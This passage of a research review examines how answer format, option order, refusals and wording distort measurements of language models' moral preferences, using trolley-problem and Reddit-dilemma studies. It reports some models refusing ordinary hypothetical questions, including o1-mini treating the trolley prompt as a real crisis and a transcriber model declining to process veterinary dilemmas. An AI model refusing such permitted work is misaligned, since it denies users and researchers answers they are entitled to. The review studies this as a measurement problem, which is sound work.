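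Reasoning explains less of the change than it appears to in the table. It was off for the Claude models both before and after the switch to a direct connection, so it can't explain why Opus's index nearly doubled at that step. Even at the maximum setting, Opus reasoned in only 17.6% of its replies, and it never reasoned on nine of the dilemmas. The further drop from 0.39 to 0.22 is a difference of three dilemmas. For DeepSeek, the program and the reasoning changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

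The program's added instructions are a more likely cause of the first change. When Won and colleagues added general instructions for an AI agent to the direct connection, Opus's P moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13. Opus refused to pick a letter in 85 of 720 replies without these instructions and in none with them. However, these general instructions didn't reproduce the pattern of choices that Opus showed in Anthropic's program, whose exact instructions aren't public.

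A later model, Claude Opus 5, also shows that a model can avoid position lock without reasoning. On English versions of the dilemmas, it wrote no reasoning at the two lowest effort settings, yet it was locked on at most one dilemma and had an index of about 0.95. At the highest setting, it reasoned in 21.8% of its replies, and its index hardly changed.

Translation affected the answers. Won and colleagues repeated the test in English with every model except DeepSeek. P changed by 0.15 to 0.26 on average, and each model reversed its choice on two to six dilemmas. The index rose for most models, and for Opus it rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Opus still had a lower index than Haiku, as it did in every condition where Won and colleagues compared the two.

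### Whether a locked answer means indifference

If a model answers "B" in both orders because it has no preference, then 50% is a fair summary of its view. *Utility Engineering* defends this interpretation with the example of GPT-4o, which tended to answer "A" in both orders when a car and a sum of money were about equally attractive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when the options were close. Averaging the two orders, which turns these answers into ties, also made the fitted preferences much better at predicting the same model's other choices.

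Results on investments support the same conclusion. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that moving an option could change how strongly a model favoured it. The ranking of the options stayed fairly stable, and the model's choices changed only when it was close to indifferent.

But a lock can also override a clear preference, as Llama 2's bias towards "(B)" did in Oh and Demberg's easy test. DeepSeek's answers fit either explanation, since reasoning may have revealed preferences that the lock had hidden or created new ones.

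A more direct approach is to give the model a neutral option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) did this when testing whether GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model appeared to rank the countries. With a neutral fifth option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

A "no preference" option would also be useful on locked dilemmas. A model that switched to "no preference" on those dilemmas but kept its choices on the others would probably be indifferent about the locked ones. However, a model may also choose a neutral answer to avoid a sensitive question.

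### Disagreements that survive

Position lock can hide a disagreement between two models, but it can't easily make them seem to clearly favour opposite options, because a fully locked model has a P of 0.5 and favours neither. Won and colleagues therefore counted the dilemmas on which two models had P values on opposite sides of 0.5, each more than 0.1 away from it.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed in this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas, and Haiku and Grok-3 on eight. Opposite choices accounted for 73% to 88% of the measured difference between Grok-3 and five other models, or 62% to 88% when the required margin was 0.16. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 18 dilemmas. Disagreements within the Claude family were less robust. Opus and Sonnet fell on opposite sides on seven dilemmas, but only two of those disagreements passed the 0.1 margin.

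Grok-3 probably does differ from the other models, because eight or ten opposite choices are more than the two to six that a single model reversed when the language changed. Some of the opposite choices may still be due to how the models were accessed, since they answered through different programs. Opus reversed four choices when it moved from Anthropic's program to a direct connection.

### Moral rankings that appear only in the average

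The study of moral rankings by Wasson and colleagues shows how balancing can also make a model look more orderly than it is. They compared violations of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity), which gave 21 pairs. They presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders to five models that answered without reasoning.

They didn't discard the pairs whose answer changed with the order. They treated each order as a separate set of choices, which gave 60 sets, and asked whether each set was transitive. Transitivity means that if a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Without it, no ranking can describe the choices. Since models answer with probabilities, Wasson and colleagues used three tests:

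- A single ranking predicts the more likely answer to every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- A single ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 0.9. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- The probabilities could come from a model that draws one of several rankings each time it answers. Thirteen sets passed.

Even passing the strict test doesn't show that moral principles produced the ranking. Grok passed it only once, on the most severe violations in the reversed order. It ranked them, from worst to least bad, as loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, and liberty. In the original order, its ranking was almost exactly the opposite, with liberty worst and loyalty least bad.

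Position lock could produce this result. Suppose each pair lists its two principles in the order they appear on a fixed list. A model that always answers "1" will then reproduce the list as a perfect ranking, and swapping the order within every pair will reverse that ranking.

Averaging the two orders would give this model 50% on every pair. The model would still pass the first test, because a ranking may contain ties, and the third, because drawing rankings at random also gives 50%. It would fail only the strict test. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had this same combination of results, including Gemini, which had not passed the third test in any of its separate sets.

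Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an aggregation artifact and conclude that researchers should check whether a model's choices have a stable structure before comparing its values with people's. GPT-5.2 came closest to a stable structure. It passed the first test in 10 of its 12 sets, and reversing the order left its results unchanged at three of the six severity levels.

The averaged rankings may still contain some real information. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do, and averaging is meant to remove the effect of order. But people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so the models may have responded to severity rather than to the principles. Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the tidy ranking came from balancing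 the order alone.

Rankings can also be inconsistent for reasons other than option order. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. They used four wordings, both option orders and random labels. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Such cycles remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so a switch between orders can't have caused them.

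Their explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A mixture can predict better despite the low pass rate on the third test because that test requires an exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues compared predictions and allowed for some random answers. They also fitted the mixtures to all the wordings and orders together, so some of the rankings may reflect how a model responds to a particular form of the question.

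## The trolley problem: when refusals and "should I?" looked like a moral theory

A model asked to choose between two actions may choose neither. Researchers often drop such replies, and if there are many, the remaining percentages can misrepresent the model's moral views. This problem is central to a dispute over whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best total outcome, so it favours the cost–benefit option.

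### A more utilitarian ChatGPT

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A strict utilitarian would pull the lever and push the man.

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and o1-mini, a reasoning model. They wanted to know whether better reasoning would make models more utilitarian, since research on people had linked utilitarian judgments to deliberation. The trolley prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" The model then had to answer only "Yes or No" and give the number of people who would die. The footbridge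 prompt had the same form.

They sorted the replies into four classes. "Other" covers replies that discussed the dilemma without giving a clear answer, and a refusal is a reply such as "I'm afraid I cannot help with this."

| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | Other | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
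| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's answers had become "decisively more utilitarian", and asked whether models that are better at logic are also more susceptible to moral arithmetic. They cautioned that they had not varied the prompts, and two of them had reason to expect that wording would matter. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) had asked ChatGPT essentially the same question in different words, and it sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against.

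### Seven versions of the trolley question

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment on March 5, 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich tested two models that answer without reasoning, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. In 1,000 calls per model with the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o said "yes" 30.3% of the time, o3 87.2%, GPT-4o-mini 99.2% and o3-mini 100%. Evidently, a model did not need reasoning to say "yes" at a high rate.

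On March 14, Himmelreich ran seven versions of the question 100 times each. These are GPT-4o's replies, sorted by what they recommend:

| Version | Pull the lever | Don't pull | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Scenario described in full | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Scenario described, "No or Yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
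| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| "Should I NOT pull the lever?", with "yes" meaning don't pull | 55% | 1% | 44% |

The order of the options made almost no difference. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate of recommending the lever to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice ("Should I...?"), rather than to a moral rule against killing. Most of the replies that didn't recommend pulling the lever were indeed non-answers (69 of 86).

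The explanation for the refusals is less convincing. The prompt that fully describes the dilemma also ends with "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time. GPT-4o refused requests for advice only when the prompt named the dilemma without describing it. About 5% of its replies on March 5 neither answered nor explicitly refused, and mostly asked for details of the scenario that a description would have supplied. In the prompts as Himmelreich prints them, the described and "permissible" versions also leave out the request for the number of deaths, so that request may have contributed to the refusals.

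Non-answers don't explain everything either. They almost disappeared when the question was "Should you pull the lever?", but GPT-4o still said "no" 59% of the time. Himmelreich reports this result only in the supplement, while the main text emphasises that all four models converged on "yes" when the scenario was described or the question was about permissibility.

### What happens to the percentage when non-answers are dropped

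The "yes" rate for GPT-4o on the original trolley prompt depends on which replies a researcher counts. On March 5, 30.3% of all replies were "yes" and 20.7% were "no". Counting only those two answers raises the "yes" rate to 59.4%.

| GPT-4o, original trolley prompt | All replies | Refusals dropped | "Other" replies also dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 41.5% | 42.2% | 57.5% |
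| Himmelreich, March 5 | 30.3% | 35.1% | 59.4% |
| Himmelreich, March 14 | 14.0% | 17.7% | 45.2% |

GPT-4o avoided the question more often in the second experiment than in the first. This is the only reason it looks less utilitarian in the first column, since the last column is nearly the same for both experiments.

The last column drops non-answers, which assumes that those replies would have split between "yes" and "no" in the same way as the rest. GPT-4o's unanimous "yes" to the described scenario suggests that they might not have. It is safer to report all four classes, as both studies do, and to treat a refusal as a separate outcome. A refusal affects a user who wants advice, but it doesn't count as choosing the rule option.

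Even the line between a refusal and an "other" reply can change the result. GPT-4o often apologised, said it couldn't give a simple answer, and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich followed Pfeffer and colleagues in classing such replies as "other", which put refusals at 13.7% of replies on March 5. If any reply with refusal language counted as a refusal, the figure would be 43.6%. With refusals dropped, the "yes" rate would be 53.7% under this stricter rule instead of 35.1%.

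Pfeffer and colleagues left refusals out of their graph because they thought the refusals probably came from restrictions on violent content. Leaving them out raises o1-mini's "yes" rate on the footbridge dilemma from 40% to 60%. Himmelreich found that in 28 of its refusals, o1-mini responded as if the dilemma were a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services.

In the original experiment, GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the trolley problem was 58 percentage points below o3-mini's. Non-answers (refusals and evasions) account for 27 of those points, and GPT-4o's "no" replies account for the other 31. In Himmelreich's first round, the gap was 70 points, of which non-answers account for 49. Non-answers therefore explain much of the apparent difference in moral outlook, though slightly less than half of it in the original data.

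The same choice affects studies that offer models a neutral option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once by asking the model which of two values mattered more in the abstract and once by recording which values the model favored in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

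When the largest Llama 3.1 model had to choose every time, agreement between its stated values and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. Agreement rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and Mahajan and colleagues dropped those answers. When they did the same with the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. Depending on the answer format, a reader could conclude from this study that models act on their stated values or that they ignore them.

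### Which versions ask the same thing

A changed answer is an artifact only if the question stays the same. Printing "No or Yes" clearly doesn't alter the question. Describing the scenario doesn't alter it much either, because it adds only facts that anyone familiar with the trolley problem already knows. GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 100% between those versions is therefore the best evidence that its original answers didn't reflect a moral theory.

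"Is it permissible?" is a different moral question from "should I?". Giving most of your savings to a stranger is permissible, but it doesn't follow that you should. Someone who finds both pulling the lever and leaving it alone acceptable can consistently call pulling permissible but decline to recommend it. A utilitarian must also say that pulling is required. GPT-4o's 99% on permissibility therefore shows acceptance of the sacrifice, which many non-utilitarians share.

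Asking "Should you?" changes who acts. A utilitarian would consider that irrelevant, but others may think a machine shouldn't decide who dies. GPT-4o's 59% "no" rate could reflect that view or be another effect of wording.

The version with "NOT" keeps the decision the same and reverses what "yes" means, so it can form a flip pair with the original prompt. Counting only clear answers, the stance z and bias b are:

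| Model | Pulls when "yes" means pull | Pulls when "no" means pull | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 98% | +0.43 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 9% | +0.09 | +0.91 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | +1.00 | 0 |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | +1.00 | 0 |

The pair isn't perfectly matched, because the "NOT" version also spells out the two answers ("Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever"). GPT-4o's 45% comes from only 31 replies.

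GPT-4o-mini said "yes" 91% of the time even when "yes" meant leaving the five to die. Negative questions are confusing, so some of those replies may be misreadings. Either way, its unanimous "yes" to the original prompt is poor evidence that it favours pulling the lever. This weakens one of Himmelreich's main arguments, which uses GPT-4o-mini to show that a model can give utilitarian answers without reasoning. Himmelreich mentions the result in a footnote and says it isn't clear what to make of the model. GPT-4o is a better example because it recommended pulling the lever in every reply to the described scenario. However, Himmelreich didn't test that description with the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed.

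The two reasoning models recommended pulling the lever regardless of which word stood for that choice. This supports Himmelreich's suggestion that reasoning makes answers more robust rather than more utilitarian, at least on this dilemma.

### What survives on the footbridge

The footbridge results give Pfeffer and colleagues more support. The table shows how often each model said "yes" to pushing the man, with refusals in brackets where there were more than 2%:

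| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Scenario described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% (3%) |

When Himmelreich described the scenario, the reasoning models often recommended pushing the man and the other two never did. The original prompt had hidden most of this difference because the reasoning models usually refused to answer it. On the trolley problem, non-answers had instead made the models look more different from each other.

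Option order also affected the answers. With "No" printed first, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. o3-mini's "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. The rate of "yes" answers hardly changed in either model, so a researcher who reported only that rate would have missed the effect.

GPT-4o-mini's answers about pushing the man are coherent, since a person can think it is permissible but not advisable. The answers from o3 are harder to reconcile, because anything a person should do must also be permissible. It recommended pushing in 43% of replies to the described scenario but called it permissible in only 9% of replies to the permissibility question. That prompt named the dilemma without describing it, which may explain the difference. Asking the permissibility question with the description included would show whether it does.

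It is also uncertain whether reasoning itself makes a model more willing to push. Himmelreich compared two reasoning models with two non-reasoning models, but they differ in other ways too. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test. In Huang's tests of three newer OpenAI models, ratings shifted modestly towards the cost–benefit option at high reasoning effort.

### Thirty per cent, then fourteen

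Himmelreich gave the same version of GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on March 5 and March 14, but the share of "yes" answers fell from 30.3% to 14%. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the first session, the share was between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the 1,000 calls.

Most of the drop came from a rise in non-answers, from 49% to 69%. If GPT-4o had kept its earlier balance between "yes" and "no", about 18 of its 31 clear answers on March 14 would have been "yes". The actual number was 14, a difference that chance could explain. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. With each reply, OpenAI returns a code that identifies the system behind it, but Himmelreich didn't record these codes.

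A model's weights can stay fixed while other parts of the service change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points to differences in hardware, the software that runs the model, and how many requests the provider processes together. The same name can also start to refer to a different model. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on a materials science task for 18 months and found that their accuracy changed abruptly on November 20, 2024. OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o with that date, so a new model probably replaced the old one.

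The drift Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. The model's order effect halved in the summer of 2026, but its bias between "approve" and "oppose" questions stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas. Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights behind an existing model name, but that the surrounding system can change. Huang found little drift in two other models. When given identical prompts two to four weeks apart, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time.

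Researchers can check for drift by repeating part of the first round whenever they collect more data. Himmelreich could detect the drop because the second round included the original prompt. Without it, comparing the new prompts with the March 5 results would have mixed the effects of wording and time. Soon nobody will be able to repeat the experiment in the ordinary way, because OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026 and the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on January 14, 2027.

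### The case for leaving the questionnaire alone

Rewording a question makes it harder to compare models with people. People's answers also depend on wording, so if a model gets a revised question and people got the original, the revision could cause any difference between their answers.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas with the same wording, options and rating scales that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had received in earlier studies. When a model declined because it was an AI without moral preferences, they sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. The follow-up avoids dropping replies and makes the test more like a questionnaire that requires an answer. But a choice the model makes when pressed may differ from one it makes without a follow-up, so the two are worth reporting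 separately.

Barabadi and colleagues recognised that the options' position and labels could bias the models, and ran supplementary tests with the options reordered. However, the table they cite for these tests gives the agreement between older and newer versions of each model (82.4% for ChatGPT and 70.6% for Sonnet), so it doesn't show how much the order mattered.

The original wording can also make it unclear why a model gave an answer. Both models said "no" to pushing the man off the footbridge, keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé and meeting a judge socially to win a case. In all four cases, "no" both follows the rule and means not acting, so rule-following, omission bias or a bias towards the word "no" could each produce the same answers.

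Other answers make a fixed answering habit unlikely. Both models said "yes" to taking their own son off a ventilator to save five patients. When they could push the man, flip a switch that would kill one worker, or do nothing, both chose to flip the switch. In Himmelreich's scenarios, GPT-4o likewise always recommended pulling the lever and never recommended pushing the man.

People and models read the same words when the questionnaire is unchanged, but those words may still affect them differently. Researchers who reword a question can keep the comparison fair by testing the new wording on people too, as Cheung and colleagues did.

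## Picking a verdict from a list or answering in one's own words

One way to avoid any bias from answer labels such as "yes", "no", "A" and "(B)" is to remove them and let the model answer in its own words. Two studies from 2026 tried this on moral questions, with different results. On everyday conflicts from Reddit, removing the list of verdicts changed more than half of the answers. On Huang's dilemmas, the free-text answers closely followed the preferences the same models had shown in other formats.

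The objection to forced choice goes back to a dispute about political questionnaires. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social axis. Most of those studies forced the models to pick one of the test's answer options. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, that their answers depended on how they were forced, and that the answers changed again when the models could write freely. The researchers also noted that real users rarely ask chatbots survey questions.

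Many researchers still use the forced-choice format because it makes large comparisons practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the format for that reason but acknowledges that it misses much of what a model would say in an open-ended answer.

### The same Reddit posts in four formats

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged each post and could blame the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or say they needed more information.

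In the standard format, the model gave its verdict first and then a one-paragraph explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared this with three variations:

- The model explained first and gave its verdict afterwards.
- The instructions moved to the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions.
- The model received only the post, with no instructions and no list of verdicts. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then sorted the reply into one of five categories, with "no verdict" as the fifth.

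They ran the variations on 1,200 texts, which were 100 original posts and 1,100 edited ones, for a total of 14,400 evaluations. The structured formats gave the same verdict 67.6% of the time, and only 35.7% of cases had the same verdict in all three variations. The table shows how often each model's verdict on the original posts differed from its verdict in the standard format:

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
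|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt repeated) | 4% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions in the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| Free text | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be for typical posts, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1's four kinds of blame verdict appeared equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The first row of the table comes from the full collection, so repeating the prompt on the balanced sample would probably have produced more changes than that row shows.

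Free text mostly moved the verdicts in the writer's favour. The models blamed the writer alone in 38.2% of cases in the standard format and in 9.2% in free text, where another 21.0% of replies had no verdict. In free text, 775 verdicts went from blaming the writer, alone or with others, to clearing the writer, and 100 went the other way. Across all three variations, the totals were 1,715 and 395, a ratio of 4.3 to 1.

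By the same counts, 875 of the 4,800 free-text replies (18%) changed whether the writer was judged at fault, which is less often than the table suggests. Disagreement with the standard format averaged 55%, but about 21 of those percentage points came from replies without a verdict. Many of the other changes did not affect whether the writer was at fault, for instance when blame shifted from the other person to no one.

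Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the typical free-text reply as supportive, with practical advice, and conclude that the instructions bring out a "moral judge" that isn't the models' default. That seems right, but if so, the list of verdicts may not have caused the difference. The standard prompt also tells the model that it is a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, so removing the instructions removed that role and the request for a judgment along with the list.

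### Unstable verdicts and longer reasoning

Models were more likely to change their verdict on an edited post if their verdicts on the original had varied more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts through each model 15 times and scored how much its verdicts on each post varied, from 0 (the same verdict every time) to 1 (an even spread over the five categories). They then edited the stories, for example by retelling them in the third person, and checked which verdicts flipped. A verdict had a 15% to 25% chance of flipping at a variation of 0.05, and a 35% to 55% chance at 0.4. When they used separate runs to measure variation and flips, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

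This fits the earlier finding that wording matters most on close calls, but close calls can't fully explain why verdicts change with the answer format. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, yet 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system message. Only about 9% of verdicts that blamed the writer alone flipped after small edits to the story, but 80% changed in at least one of the other formats.

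Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a Claude model with extended thinking on the same 1,200 texts, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped, versus 22% to 28% for ordinary models switching between structured formats. All the reasoning models except o3-mini show their reasoning, which included some checking of the conclusion in 45.8% of cases. When a model checked its conclusion in every format, its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did.

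When one model checked its conclusion on a post, the others usually did too, so difficult posts probably cause both the checking and the disagreement. The association between the two therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable.

### A decision that another model transcribes

Huang also removed the answer list but still asked for a decision. Each prompt contained a dilemma with two possible courses of action, followed by one of twelve requests, such as "You must decide. What would you do?" The model had to name a single course of action in its own words, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one Claude Opus model and one GPT model, separately classified each reply as choosing the cost–benefit option, the rule option or neither.

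Both transcribers assigned the same definite choice to 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both of them scored. In all 159 disagreements, one transcriber recorded a choice and the other judged that the reply had not committed to one.

The missing 2.5% overstates how often the models avoided making a choice. More than half of those replies, 294, came from two dilemmas about a vet that the Opus transcriber refused to process. The GPT transcriber found a clear choice in 291 of the 294. Neither transcriber could find a choice in only 114 replies, or 0.5%.

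Two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they read the replies correctly. Huang therefore classified 120 difficult replies by hand without seeing the transcriptions. Huang agreed with Opus on 87.9% of the replies it had scored and with GPT on 78.3%. Most of the disagreements were again about whether the reply committed to a choice. When Huang and a transcriber both recorded a choice, it was the same one in all 91 cases for Opus and in 82 of 83 for GPT. This suggests that the transcribers usually identified the chosen option correctly, though the check rests on one person's reading.

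Across dilemmas, the free-text choices also correlated with the models' separate acceptability ratings (median 0.87 over 21 configurations, range 0.77 to 0.94). Their correlation with the stance z from balanced yes/no questions had the same median and was lowest, at 0.70, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the model with the strongest pull towards "no". That model's free-text choices correlated more strongly with its ratings (0.84), which supports the view that it had preferences its yes/no answers obscured. Huang's main data include no free-text replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the next strongest pull.

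A correlation doesn't detect a shift that moves every stance by the same amount. Suppose a model's stances on three dilemmas are −0.5, −0.1 and +0.5, and free text raises each by 0.3. The correlation is a perfect 1, although on the middle dilemma the model has gone from slightly favouring the rule option to slightly favouring the other one. Huang's result shows that free text kept the dilemmas in much the same order, but it doesn't rule out a general shift towards one course, the kind of change van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

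### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the number of categories. The verdict on a Reddit post can switch between "the other person is to blame" and "no one is to blame" without changing the advice to the writer. Huang's study offered only two courses of action. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva grouped their verdicts by whether the writer was at fault, 46.7% of the free-text changes between verdicts disappeared, so having five categories can explain only about half of the effect.

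More categories also make replies harder to sort. Researchers often measure the agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, or κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned the labels at random but in their usual proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Two people coded a sample of the free-text replies that contained extra ambiguous cases. With five categories they agreed on 66.1% of replies. Chance alone would have given about 21%, so

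κ = (0.661 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.57.

When they only had to decide whether a reply blamed the writer, they agreed on 88.7% of replies (κ = 0.76). Huang's two transcribers reached 0.985, but Huang didn't select the replies they read for difficulty.

GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted all the free-text replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, did worse than the human coders. In a check of 59 replies, it agreed with one coder on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%. It put 40% of the replies under "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the coders. Some of the 55% disagreement between free text and the standard format must therefore be sorting error, and the 21% figure for replies without a verdict is probably too high.

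Misclassified replies are less likely to explain the shift in the writer's favour. Even if every "no verdict" reply had blamed the writer alone, the share of replies doing so would have risen only from 9% to 30%, still below the 38% in the standard format. GPT-4.1-mini also agreed well with the human coders on whether a reply blamed the writer, with a κ between 0.79 and 0.90.

Huang tested newer models, which is another possible reason, but Huang's data offer little support for it. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, made a clear choice in 1,063 of 1,080 replies on the 18 main dilemmas, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 1,038. But none of Huang's models is as old as the four in the Reddit study, and nobody has run both tests on the same models.

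The request itself is the most likely source of the remaining difference. Huang told the model it had to decide, and it nearly always did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent a personal story without instructions, and the model often responded with sympathy and suggestions. Huang also asked what the model would do, while the Reddit writers had usually acted already and wanted to know if they were in the wrong, which is an obvious reason for a gentle reply.

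A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same models the Reddit posts and ask them to say in their own words whether the writer was at fault. If the answers then matched the verdicts chosen from a list, the missing request would explain most of the shift. If they still favoured the writer, the list would be a more likely cause.

### Whether forced choice exaggerates or flattens preferences

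Researchers also disagree about how forced choice distorts the strength of a preference. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute for tests of cultural values. It contrasts Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who corrected models' survey answers for order and label effects and found the results close to random, with Kabir and colleagues, who found stronger cultural effects when models did not have to choose from a list. Both findings are compatible with the idea that forced choice weakens the preferences models express, although Didenko and colleagues treat them as opposites.

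A small check in CDEval, another test of cultural values, is better evidence for exaggeration. When GPT-4 could answer freely, five of its six replies favoured neither side. A forced choice would have turned each of those five into a preference. Moore and colleagues, whom Didenko and colleagues also cite, found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

Forced choice can probably both exaggerate and flatten a model's views. A model with no clear view has to pick something, and if it picks the same option every time, it appears to have a firm preference. Position lock can instead make a model with a clear view look undecided. The Reddit results look more like exaggeration, because many firm verdicts against the writer became softer or disappeared in free text. Sonnet 4.5's yes/no answers are an example of flattening.

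Other comparisons give much lower agreement than Huang's 0.87. STONIC, a study described by Didenko and colleagues, ranked each model's values from a questionnaire and from free-text responses to situations. Across 14 configurations, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.04. But a questionnaire about general values and a story about a particular situation differ in more than their answer format.

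In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same questions in different answer formats. One passage describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma chose "undetermined" from a list but wrote "The boy" in free text. Llama chose "the girl" from the list but wrote in free text that neither was. The passage points to the boy, so Gemma was right only in free text, and Llama was wrong in both formats. Across the full test, the answer format changed the measured gender bias enough to reverse some rankings.

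### Adding a compromise to the list

Even a carefully balanced choice between two actions excludes anything else a model might recommend, such as stepping out of the call for a minute in the roommate dilemma. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added such options to 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. They gave each dilemma a compromise, which keeps something important from both sides, and a "reframed" option, which changes the conflict itself, for instance by involving someone the original options leave out.

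People and 15 models then chose from the four options in shuffled order. Both often abandoned the original pair, but the models' choices depended heavily on who had written the new options:

| Author of the added options | People who chose one of them | Models that chose one of them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 82.0% |

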